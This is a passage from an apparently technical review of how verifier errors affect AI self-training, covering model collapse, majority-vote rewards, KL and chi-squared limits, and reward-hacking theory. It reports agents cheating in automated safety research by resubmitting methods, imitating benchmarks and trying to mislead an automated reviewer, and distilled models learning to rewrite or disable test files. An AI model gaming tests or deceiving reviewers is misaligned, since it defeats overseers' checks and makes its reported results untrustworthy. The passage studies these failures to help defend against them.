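- They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%.
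- They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.
- The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark completely hidden from them.

On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and Petri showed improvement in nearly every comparison. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. This suggests that the variety of checks was much of the reason the other gains did.

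Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), sometimes in more than one way. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the agents' code and judged the suspicious cases, so the agents and their reviewer may have had the same blind spots.

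Claude Sonnet 5 also created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit score is weaker evidence of real improvement than the hidden benchmarks, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit.

These results do not refute Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing benchmarks partly because flawed human judgement is less of a concern there. They also warn that a more reward-seeking researcher could manipulate evaluations or report only its best runs, and that unknown or rare failures have no benchmark to optimise. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of safety research is measurable enough to automate soon.

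Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out. Developers could give agents the notes from finished research projects whose results are too recent for the agents to know, and compare the agents' conclusions with the human researchers'. They could also have one team hide errors in a set of papers and measure how many another team catches with AI help. If agents reached sound conclusions and reviewers found most of the planted errors, the case for automating harder research would be much stronger. If convincing but wrong papers kept passing review, success on benchmarks would be weak evidence that developers can trust an AI system's judgement that its successor is safe.

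## How do verifier errors build up over repeated rounds of self-training?

Repeated self-training tends to remove the errors that a verifier rejects and keep those it accepts. An imperfect verifier can therefore improve a model for several rounds, but the model then stalls or drifts towards the verifier's mistakes. The risk is greater when the model judges its own outputs, because its verdicts change as the model changes. Gains also shrink when the verifier makes no mistakes, so a slowdown is not always due to verifier errors.

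### How good a verifier must be to prevent collapse

A model that trains repeatedly on unfiltered generated data often gets worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. Errors in one generation's outputs become training data for the next, and rare but valid kinds of output gradually disappear.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate a verifier must be to prevent this in a simple case. A generator sorts data points into two classes and gets a share *p* of the labels wrong. A verifier discards some of the labelled points, and a new classifier trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the new classifier is perfect if *p* is below a breakdown point:

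$$p_* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\varphi}$$

Here *ψ* is the verifier's false-positive rate and *φ* is the share of correct labels it accepts. If *p* is above the breakdown point, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth.

The condition is equivalent to a precision above 50%, because the classifier learns whichever accepted label is more common. The verifier from the earlier table, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, has a breakdown point of about 0.947. It would be good enough for a generator that is wrong 90% of the time, where its precision is 67%, but not for one that is wrong 99% of the time, where its precision is 15%. With no verifier, the breakdown point is 0.5.

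The threshold is so sharp and lenient only because the analysis assumes two classes and unlimited data. The analysis also covers only one round of training. In an experiment with news summaries, Feng and colleagues found that a stronger model is not always a better verifier. Training on Llama-2's summaries worked better when Llama-2 selected them than when the newer Llama-3 did.

### Early gains, then the verifier's bias

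Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed many rounds of training. They used linear regression, where the goal is to estimate a set of true coefficients, *θ*\*. The verifier has its own approximation, *θ*<sub>c</sub>, which they call its "knowledge center". Training takes four steps:

1. Fit a first estimate to a small amount of real data.
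2. Use the estimate to generate synthetic data points.
3. Have the verifier accept the points that lie close enough to what *θ*<sub>c</sub> predicts.
4. Fit a new estimate to the accepted points alone, and repeat from step 2.

The error after one round comes from variance, which is chance error due to scarce real data and noisy synthetic data, and from bias, which is consistent error in one direction. Filtering reduces variance, because many of the points far from the verifier's predictions reflect chance errors in the first estimate. But it adds bias whenever *θ*<sub>c</sub> differs from *θ*\*. A round of training helps if the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. Generating more data removes only the noise in the synthetic points, so even a perfect verifier cannot fully correct the estimate in one round.

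Over many rounds, bias decides the outcome. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate after *k* rounds, *θ*<sub>k</sub>, satisfies

$$E\|\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\, E\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{noise}$$

where *ρ* is a constant below 1. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the estimate converges to *θ*<sub>c</sub>. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not change the destination.

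Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, and each round halves the distance to the centre. A first estimate of 9.2 becomes 10.1, then 10.55, then 10.775. The error falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in the first round, then rises towards 1, which is worse than at the start. A first estimate of 13 would improve in every round, but its error would also level off at 1. Early gains are therefore a poor guide to the final result. In this model, repeated self-training improves the estimate in the long run only if the verifier's centre is closer to the truth than the first estimate was.

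Yi and colleagues found similar behaviour in a generator of handwritten digits that started from only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, the verifier kept the 10% of generated images it rated most realistic for each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached an FID score of 21.17 (a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on those images. The verifier's selections thus passed on much of what it had learned from images the generator never saw. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse.

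The theory assumes a single correct set of coefficients, which may have no counterpart in language. It also does not allow for exploitation of the verifier. The estimate converges to *θ*<sub>c</sub>, so its final error is no larger than the verifier's bias, whereas a policy that learns to produce a trigger word can end up much further from the truth.

### Errors the verifier cannot detect

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, divide a model's wrong outputs into a detectable part *d*, which the verifier rejects, and a blind part *b*, which it accepts. Both are shares of all outputs. One round of training changes them to

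$$d' = (1-c)\,d \qquad\qquad b' = b - \gamma\,(d - d') + \alpha b$$

Training corrects a share *c* of the detectable errors, and *γ* measures how much of this improvement carries over to the blind errors. The last term, *αb*, represents reinforcement. The accepted errors enter the training data as if they were correct, so the model learns to make more of them.

For example, let *d* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1, *c* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.1. In the first round, detectable error halves to 0.15. The carry-over removes 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 of blind error and reinforcement adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which leaves 0.095. In the second round, the carry-over removes only 0.0075 while reinforcement adds 0.0095, so blind error starts to rise:

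| Round | Detectable error | Blind error | Total error | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.1000 | 0.400 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.1500 | 0.0950 | 0.245 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.0750 | 0.0970 | 0.172 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 0.1030 | 0.140 | 73% |

The verifier never changes, but its false-positive rate almost triples because most of the remaining errors are ones it misses. If it has no false negatives, it accepts 96% of outputs after three rounds, although only 86% are correct. Total error is lowest in round 4 and then grows to about 19% by round 10.

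The outcome depends on what the developers do with accepted outputs. If they train only on a stronger model's corrections of the rejected outputs, *α* is zero. Blind error then falls to *b* − *γd*, or 0.07 in this example, but no further.

These simplified equations assume that the verifier always misses the same kinds of error, that the questions come from a fixed distribution, that *c*, *γ* and *α* stay constant, and that errors in the stronger model's corrections fade away. They also allow blind error to grow without limit, which is impossible. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, which used a simple classifier, the carry-over was strong enough to outweigh reinforcement. Over eight rounds, blind error fell from 33% of outputs to 30% with reinforcement and to 25% without it. Whether blind error rises late, as it does in the example, therefore depends on the parameters.

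There is more evidence that the false-positive rate rises. Rajput and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge answers to school mathematics problems without seeing the answer key. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. Gupta and Joshi cite another verifier that had no reference answers. Its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generating model got stronger. Both results compare different models, not successive rounds of training.

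Rajput and colleagues also ran the loop on real language models, training a 7-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's corrections of its rejected answers, and the trained model got worse. Even after the stronger model replaced the rejected answers, between 14% and 32% of the answers reaching users in each round were wrong, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. The researchers attribute the decline to training on unusually hard examples in another model's style, so this single run does not test the equations.

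### When the model supplies its own verdict

A model often produces good outputs that it cannot identify. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues and had it propose 50 candidate answers per problem. At least one candidate was within 1% of the correct answer for 60.4% of problems, but the candidate the model rated most likely was within 1% for only 19.2%.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how well a model can make this selection. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the outputs a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all outputs. Suppose a model gives five answers to a question, three of them correct, and accepts three of the five, two of which are correct. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the gap is positive exactly when Youden's index is positive (here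 it is about 0.17).

The gap varies widely by task and model. On trivia questions it was below one point for every size of Qwen-2 model tested, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check in principle, but only the largest models gained from checking their own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, compared with about 2 points on school mathematics. When it checked the smallest Qwen-2 model's answers, the gap was more than 20 points. With the roles reversed, the answers that the smallest model accepted were less accurate than the largest model's answers overall.

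When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on outputs the models themselves had accepted, the gap in accuracy between accepted outputs and all outputs fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models solved more questions when allowed a few attempts at each, but fewer when allowed many. The researchers suspect the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

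Majority voting is another way for a model to produce its own verdicts. The model answers each question several times, and its most common answer serves as the answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start of one study, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The rewards were more accurate because wrong answers vary. Even when the majority answer is wrong, the verifier correctly rejects any output with a different wrong answer. Training this way on a small set of competition problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on them from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the model may have seen the problems before.

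Self-training can make a verifier less accurate if the verifier rewards whichever answer is most common. Suppose 10% of a policy's outputs are correct, 30% give the same wrong answer, and the other 60% are spread over many different wrong answers. The verifier wrongly rewards the 30% and wrongly rejects the correct 10%, so its verdicts are right only for the scattered 60%. As training makes the rewarded answer more common, the scattered answers disappear. Once every output gives the rewarded answer, the average reward is 100% and every verdict is wrong.

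In one longer run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. A study of several self-generated rewards found that, with a training set of normal size, all of them eventually led to collapse, by roughly step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In a further study, adding true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers deliberately chose which problems to label, but labelling a random 20% did not help.

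A model trained on majority votes can collapse even as the votes become more accurate. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward and tested it on competition problems. All three runs collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three updates. Between two updates in one run, the vote's accuracy on the training questions rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and the votes became more unanimous, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

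### Several rounds with an outside check

An outside check can sustain improvement for longer, as in Zhou and colleagues' video game experiment, where the launch rate rose in all three rounds. But a check on final answers may still let bad reasoning through. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, compared several checks over five rounds. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems and then trained on those that passed.

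The strictest check required a correct final answer and three further things. At least 80% of the calculations that a program could extract had to be right, named quantities could not change without explanation, and counts had to be non-negative whole numbers. The table shows accuracy on separate test problems:

| Check | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
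| Majority vote | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Final answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Final answer and reasoning | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

After one round, checking the reasoning looked slightly worse than checking only the final answer. Its advantage appeared in later rounds, which fits Zhang's explanation that flawed reasoning accumulates when the model trains on it repeatedly. The reasoning check rejected 34% of the solutions with a correct final answer. If the goal is sound reasoning, those solutions were false positives of the answer check.

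That explanation is plausible but not certain. The check uses simple text patterns, so it must reject some sound solutions, although a manual audit of 100 rejected ones suggested that this was rare. It also passes any solution where it finds no calculations. A policy could have exploited this by hiding its arithmetic, but among solutions with a correct answer, the share with no readable calculations fell from about 22% in the first round to 12% in the last. Part of the gain may therefore come from writing out more of the working, not from avoiding bad reasoning. The experiment also covers only one model and one training set.

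Gains from self-training can shrink from one round to the next even when the verifier makes essentially no errors. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote short programs to transform text, such as names or dates. The model saw two examples of each transformation, and an exact interpreter tested its program on hidden examples. The model then trained on its own successful programs. Averaged over four training runs, the share of easy tasks it could solve within eight attempts rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

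With more attempts, the untrained model did better. The table gives the results for one of the runs:

| | Easy, 8 attempts | Easy, 64 attempts | Hard, 8 attempts | Hard, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The untrained model also did better at 64 attempts in the other three runs. Strozzi concludes that self-training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that it lost some rarer ones. A plateau is therefore weak evidence of verifier error, because training only on the model's own successes has a limit regardless of verifier error. The limit may not apply to every method. Strozzi cites a study in which a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning, and with measures to encourage exploration, solved problems that the original model never had.

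Progress between rounds is also easy to misjudge. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem. On the second test, the model appeared to have learned to solve six problems and forgotten nine. Most of this noise arose because the server processed many requests together, which can change a model's answers even at settings meant to make them deterministic. Sampling many answers per problem didn't prevent false signs of progress. Of 25 competition problems that the untrained model had failed 128 times each, it solved seven at least once in another 128 attempts. Noise of this size is one reason to use statistical rules for deciding whether to keep a new model.

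A rise in average accuracy can hide substantial damage from self-training. Xu and colleagues compared three rounds of training with repeated tests of the untrained model to separate real changes from noise. They trained one model in the style of STaR, keeping its own solutions if the final answer was correct. On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems that it had previously solved at least half the time. Comparable tests of the untrained model showed a median of eight apparent losses. The researchers chose the 1,163 problems to make losses visible, so the rate would be lower on ordinary problems.

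The audit also supports Strozzi's conclusion. Xu and colleagues identified 22 competition problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Self-training clearly improved results on at most two of them, while training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

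### Hacking inherited from another model

Verifier errors can also pass from one model to another. Developers often begin by training a model on a stronger model's solutions, filtered by a verifier, a practice called distillation. Khalifa and colleagues tested what happens when a few hacks get through the filter. They asked the model to write a program that combines given numbers to reach a target, and gave it both the program to complete and the file that tests it. The model could solve the problem or rewrite the files so that the test would pass.

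OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these were hacks, in which o4-mini had failed to find an answer and passed some other way, such as by rewriting the test. Models trained on the kept solutions hardly ever hacked at first, so testing them at that stage would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

The effect appeared during reinforcement learning, when passing the test earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to hack within 100 steps, and by the end they hacked more than 96% of the problems. As they hacked more, they became worse at solving the problems honestly. Neither model learned to hack when it went through the same reinforcement learning without distillation.

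A distilled model may also inherit its method of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B, distilled from o4-mini's solutions, almost always disabled the test, which was one of the methods in those solutions. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without distillation, changed the target to a number it could reach.

Other models were less susceptible. After the same distillation, with 1.2% hacks, Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to hack, and two smaller models, including Llama-3.2-3B, hacked less than 20% of the time. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time at every level, but started sooner when the share of hacks was higher. The other two models hacked least at 5%.

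Gupta and Joshi report that filtering the solutions by whether they truly solve the problem removes the inherited hacking. This filtering is simple for arithmetic, where a program can compute the right answer independently of the test file. On most programming tasks, the tests are the only automatic check, so a hack that passes them would stay in the training data.

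## Can a verifier's error rate be bounded before training starts?

Sampling a model's outputs before training can bound the verifier's error rate on outputs from that model. The bound carries over to the trained model only if there is a limit on how much training can change the model's outputs. A cap on how much more likely any single output can become gives a useful guarantee. The KL penalty that many developers use guarantees very little about rare errors, although they may stay rare in typical cases.

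### What sampling can prove

Suppose a developer collects *n* wrong outputs and the verifier rejects them all. If its false-positive rate were *f*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A test in which the verifier rejects all 3,000 wrong outputs therefore bounds its false-positive rate at 0.1%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 wrong outputs. An oracle must confirm that each output is wrong. If the verifier accepts one, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

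The rule assumes that the outputs are independent, but a verifier often makes the same mistake on several answers to one question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of groups of eight outputs in which the correlation between verifier failures was 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. Eight such outputs carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, by the standard correction for clustered samples. If a test found no errors in 3,000 outputs in groups of eight, the bound would then be about 0.5% rather than 0.1%.

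The rule also assumes that later outputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, with the same model answering the same kinds of question. Training breaks this assumption because its purpose is to change the distribution. If a false positive starts at one output in 10,000 and becomes 5% more common with each update, it reaches one output in ten after about 142 updates. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates. This growth is how a verifier with a very low initial error rate could still ruin a policy in the trigger-word experiments.

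### When no output can become much likelier

Let *ε* be the probability that the original model produces a false positive, an output the verifier wrongly accepts. Suppose training makes no output more than *C* times as likely as before. The probability of a false positive is the sum of the probabilities of all such outputs. Training multiplies each term by at most *C*, so the trained model produces a false positive with probability at most *Cε*.

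Best-of-*N* selection limits how much the system can amplify a verifier's errors. The model generates *N* outputs, and the system submits the one the verifier scores highest. The system can submit an output only if it is among the *N* draws, so the chance of submitting it is at most *N* times the chance of generating it in a single draw. If a single draw is a false positive with probability *ε*, the probability of submitting a false positive is therefore at most *Nε*.

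*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that submit an output the verifier has accepted. False positives lower the success rate by at most *N* times the average false-positive rate, where *N* is the number of attempts. If that rate is 0.1%, the reduction is at most one percentage point with 10 attempts, but with 1,000 attempts the bound is 100 percentage points, which allows any reduction.

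A verifier can come close to its worst case on hard questions, because precision falls as correct answers become rarer. By the reasoning in *Mining or Synthesis?*, if a verifier with a false-positive rate of 1% accepts only one output in 64, about 64% of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

In rejection sampling, *C* depends on how selective the verifier is. If it accepts a fifth of the outputs and the new model reproduces those outputs in the same proportions, each becomes five times more likely, so an *ε* of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. Real fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this limit, because the model also generalises from the accepted outputs to others that the verifier never saw. GRPO doesn't guarantee one either, because its clipping rule restricts single updates, not the total change over a run.

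### Why a KL limit guarantees so little

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. It is the average logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, taken over the trained policy's outputs. A KL divergence of 5 corresponds to a typical increase by a factor of *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. A limit on KL divergence restricts only the average, so some outputs can become far more than 148 times likelier.

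Let *q* be the trained policy's probability of producing a false positive, and let *K* be the limit on KL divergence. The worst case follows in four steps:

1. Divide all possible outputs into false positives and everything else. Grouping outputs in this way cannot increase the KL divergence, so

$$K \ge q\ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}$$

2. Separate the logarithms. One of the resulting terms, (1 − *q*) ln(1/(1 − *ε*)), is never negative, so dropping it leaves a valid inequality.
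3. The terms that contain only *q* are *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). Their sum is lowest when *q* is one half, where it equals −ln 2. Therefore *K* ≥ *q* ln(1/*ε*) − ln 2.
4. Rearranging gives the bound:

$$q \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

For *K* = 5 and *ε* = 0.001, the bound is 5.69/6.91, or about 82%. This is nearly tight, because solving the inequality in step 1 exactly shows that a policy within the limit could produce false positives 80% of the time.

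Better testing hardly helps, because the bound depends on the logarithm of *ε*. Reducing the false positive rate a thousandfold, to one in a million, only halves the bound, to 41%. A bound of 10% would require *ε* to be near 10<sup>−25</sup>, a rate no one could confirm by sampling.

A limit on chi-squared divergence is much stricter about rare outputs. It averages the ratio itself (minus one) instead of its logarithm, so an output that has become a million times likelier counts as roughly a million, not as 14. With a chi-squared limit of *X*, the probability of a false positive is at most

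$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{X\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) derives the same contrast for a single rare action with initial probability *δ*. A fixed KL limit allows the action's probability to rise to the order of 1/ln(1/*δ*), while a chi-squared limit allows it to rise only to the order of √*δ*.

The table compares three limits. Any policy that meets the limit in the top row also meets the other two:

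| Limit on training | Worst case if *ε* = 0.001 | *ε* needed for a 10% ceiling | Clean samples needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output more than 148 times likelier | 15% | 0.0007 | 4,400 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 147 | 38% | 0.00007 | 44,000 |
| KL divergence at most 5 | 82% | 2 × 10<sup>−25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

KL divergence has an advantage over total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between outputs. A 10% limit on total variation distance would allow false positives to reach 10% even if the original model never produced any. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) prefers KL divergence because a bad outcome that is impossible under the original policy stays impossible under any finite KL limit. However, the paper also shows that an unprecedented event can allow an agent under a KL limit to follow a simple reward-maximising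 policy.

### Why typical cases may be milder

The worst case occurs only if the entire KL allowance goes toward making false positives more likely, and training doesn't favor this if correct answers earn the same reward. Suppose the original model gives accepted correct answers 20% of the time and false positives 0.1% of the time. The policy that gets every output accepted with the least KL divergence raises the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. Its divergence is only 1.6, and about 0.5% of its outputs are false positives, compared with a worst-case bound of 33% for that divergence.

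*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty approaches this mild policy as the penalty shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the verifier's verdict on a given output never changes.

Real training may not find that policy. Without a penalty, a policy that produces only false positives also earns full reward, and gradient updates may reach it first if one trick works on every question. The mild case also requires a model that can already do the task. If accepted correct answers were as rare as false positives, at 0.1% each, half of the same "best" policy's outputs would be wrong.

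The kind of reward also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls only slowly as its size grows. With such errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which a KL penalty works much better. The heavy-tailed failure requires scores without an upper limit, so it does not apply to a verifier that only accepts or rejects.

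### Low average error, poor results

Regret is the amount by which a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. A reward can be accurate on a test sample while the policy trained on it has high regret, which theorists call an error-regret mismatch. The problem is older than RLVR. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that a few states with corrupted rewards can cause nearly the worst possible regret. They also cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who showed in 2023 that a policy eventually overoptimises a learned reward, after which increasing the measured reward no longer improves results.

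Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy, meaning a substitute for the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Apart from rewards that treat every policy alike, a proxy meets this condition across all policies that can randomise their actions only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not relax the condition.

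A low error rate is not enough, as a small example shows. Suppose one policy answers a question correctly half the time and otherwise gives wrong answers that the verifier rejects. Another is never right, but 60% of the time it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The verifier gives the second policy a higher average score, 0.6 to 0.5. The same can happen with any verifier that accepts even one wrong answer that a policy can produce on demand, however rarely the original model produces it.

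Random errors, by contrast, do not make a verifier hackable in this sense, provided its error rates are the same for every output and question and *J* is positive. A policy's average reward then rises whenever its accuracy does, even if the verifier gets 40% of its verdicts wrong.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict because it counts tiny losses of true reward and policies that training might never reach. A hackable proxy therefore does not always lead to hacking. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, some unhackable proxy exists that neither treats them all alike nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Gradient training, however, can move through a continuous range of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation.

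Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn such a limit into a guarantee. They start from a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is *r* on the original policy's behaviour. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where *χ*² is the chi-squared divergence between the behaviour of the trained and original policies. A higher correlation permits more optimisation before the guarantee disappears.

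The earlier model has 20% correct answers and 0.1% false positives. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the correlation between verdict and correctness is 0.997. For the mild policy, *χ*² is about 4, and the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 94% (the true accuracy is 99.5%). For a policy that produces only false positives, *χ*² is 999 and the guarantee is useless, even though the correlation on the original outputs is the same.

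Laidlaw and colleagues also tested five environments in which the proxy correlated with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Optimising speed led self-driving cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the main road moving while other drivers waited indefinitely. Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the original policy's in all five environments. The table shows three of them, with higher numbers being better:

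| | Traffic (thousands) | Blood glucose control (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |

The difference between KL and chi-squared was much smaller here than in the worst-case bounds. In the glucose task, the choice between penalizing actions and penalizing states mattered more. Small changes in each insulin dose added up to dangerous glucose levels, so a penalty on individual actions did not prevent this, but a penalty on the states the policy reached did. The same could happen with an AI agent that takes many steps, although the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for single chatbot responses. The results use the best penalty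 strength for each method, which a developer could identify only by measuring the true reward.

### Measured error rates do shift

A verifier's error rate can change greatly with the model it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this result as a rise in false positives from 32% to 83%. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its *J* on Qwen3-32B's answers would be only 0.17.

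The researchers compared the models on problems that each of them sometimes got wrong, so the difference was not simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easy to spot. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Harder problems made the judges reject more correct answers, but did not consistently change the share of wrong answers they caught. Gupta and Joshi report that false negatives rose from 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% in the hardest. The judges tended to solve each problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own solutions were often wrong.

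Using a stronger judge only partly solves the problem. As a judge, GPT-4o improved accuracy only slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B when the answers came from strong models or the problems were very hard. Developers training a frontier model have a similar problem, since few judges are clearly stronger than that model.

There is less direct evidence from training a single policy. Gupta and Joshi report that when Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to train on medical questions, the share of criteria a weak judge newly marked as met that it had wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, and the errors of the leaky Python tests did not become more common either. For verifiers with a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi therefore consider it a hypothesis that errors grow as the policy improves.

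### The ceiling set by the highest-scoring mistakes

Many verifiers give a score, and developers choose the cutoff for acceptance. Raising the cutoff reduces both the false-positive rate *F* and the share of correct outputs accepted, *T*. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows *T* for each value of *F*.

Dorner and colleagues analysed a system that keeps generating answers to a question until one passes. Its accuracy is the verifier's precision. As the cutoff rises, *T* and *F* both usually shrink towards zero, and the accuracy approaches

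$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

where *π* is the model's accuracy on a single attempt and *s* is the slope of the ROC curve at zero false positives. The slope measures how much likelier a correct output is than a wrong one to get a top score. If the model is right 20% of the time and *s* is 10, no amount of further sampling raises accuracy above 71%. If *s* is 100, the ceiling is 96%. Accuracy can approach 100% only if the slope is infinite or some cutoff accepts correct outputs without accepting any wrong ones. Best-of-*N* selection has the same ceiling.

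Tests with few attempts do not reveal this ceiling, because their results depend on the opposite end of the curve, where the verifier accepts almost everything. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early results can lead to an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. Even if each increase in *F* brings a smaller gain in *T*, accuracy could stop improving immediately or reach 100%.

The effect appeared with Qwen3-1.7B on a school mathematics question. Several verifiers gave almost identical results for best-of-*N* selection with up to three answers, but their results diverged with more. On the full set of school problems, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers with few answers, but not with many.

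Dorner and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have the same limit, since its best policy approaches the rejection-sampling policy as the KL penalty shrinks. The limit would apply to errors that the verifier repeats every time it sees the same output. Training can overcome random errors because they average out over many checks. Training can also end far below the limit if the policy learns an exploit. An audit should therefore focus on the outputs that the verifier scores highest, where a few mistakes have the greatest effect.

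### What developers can measure instead

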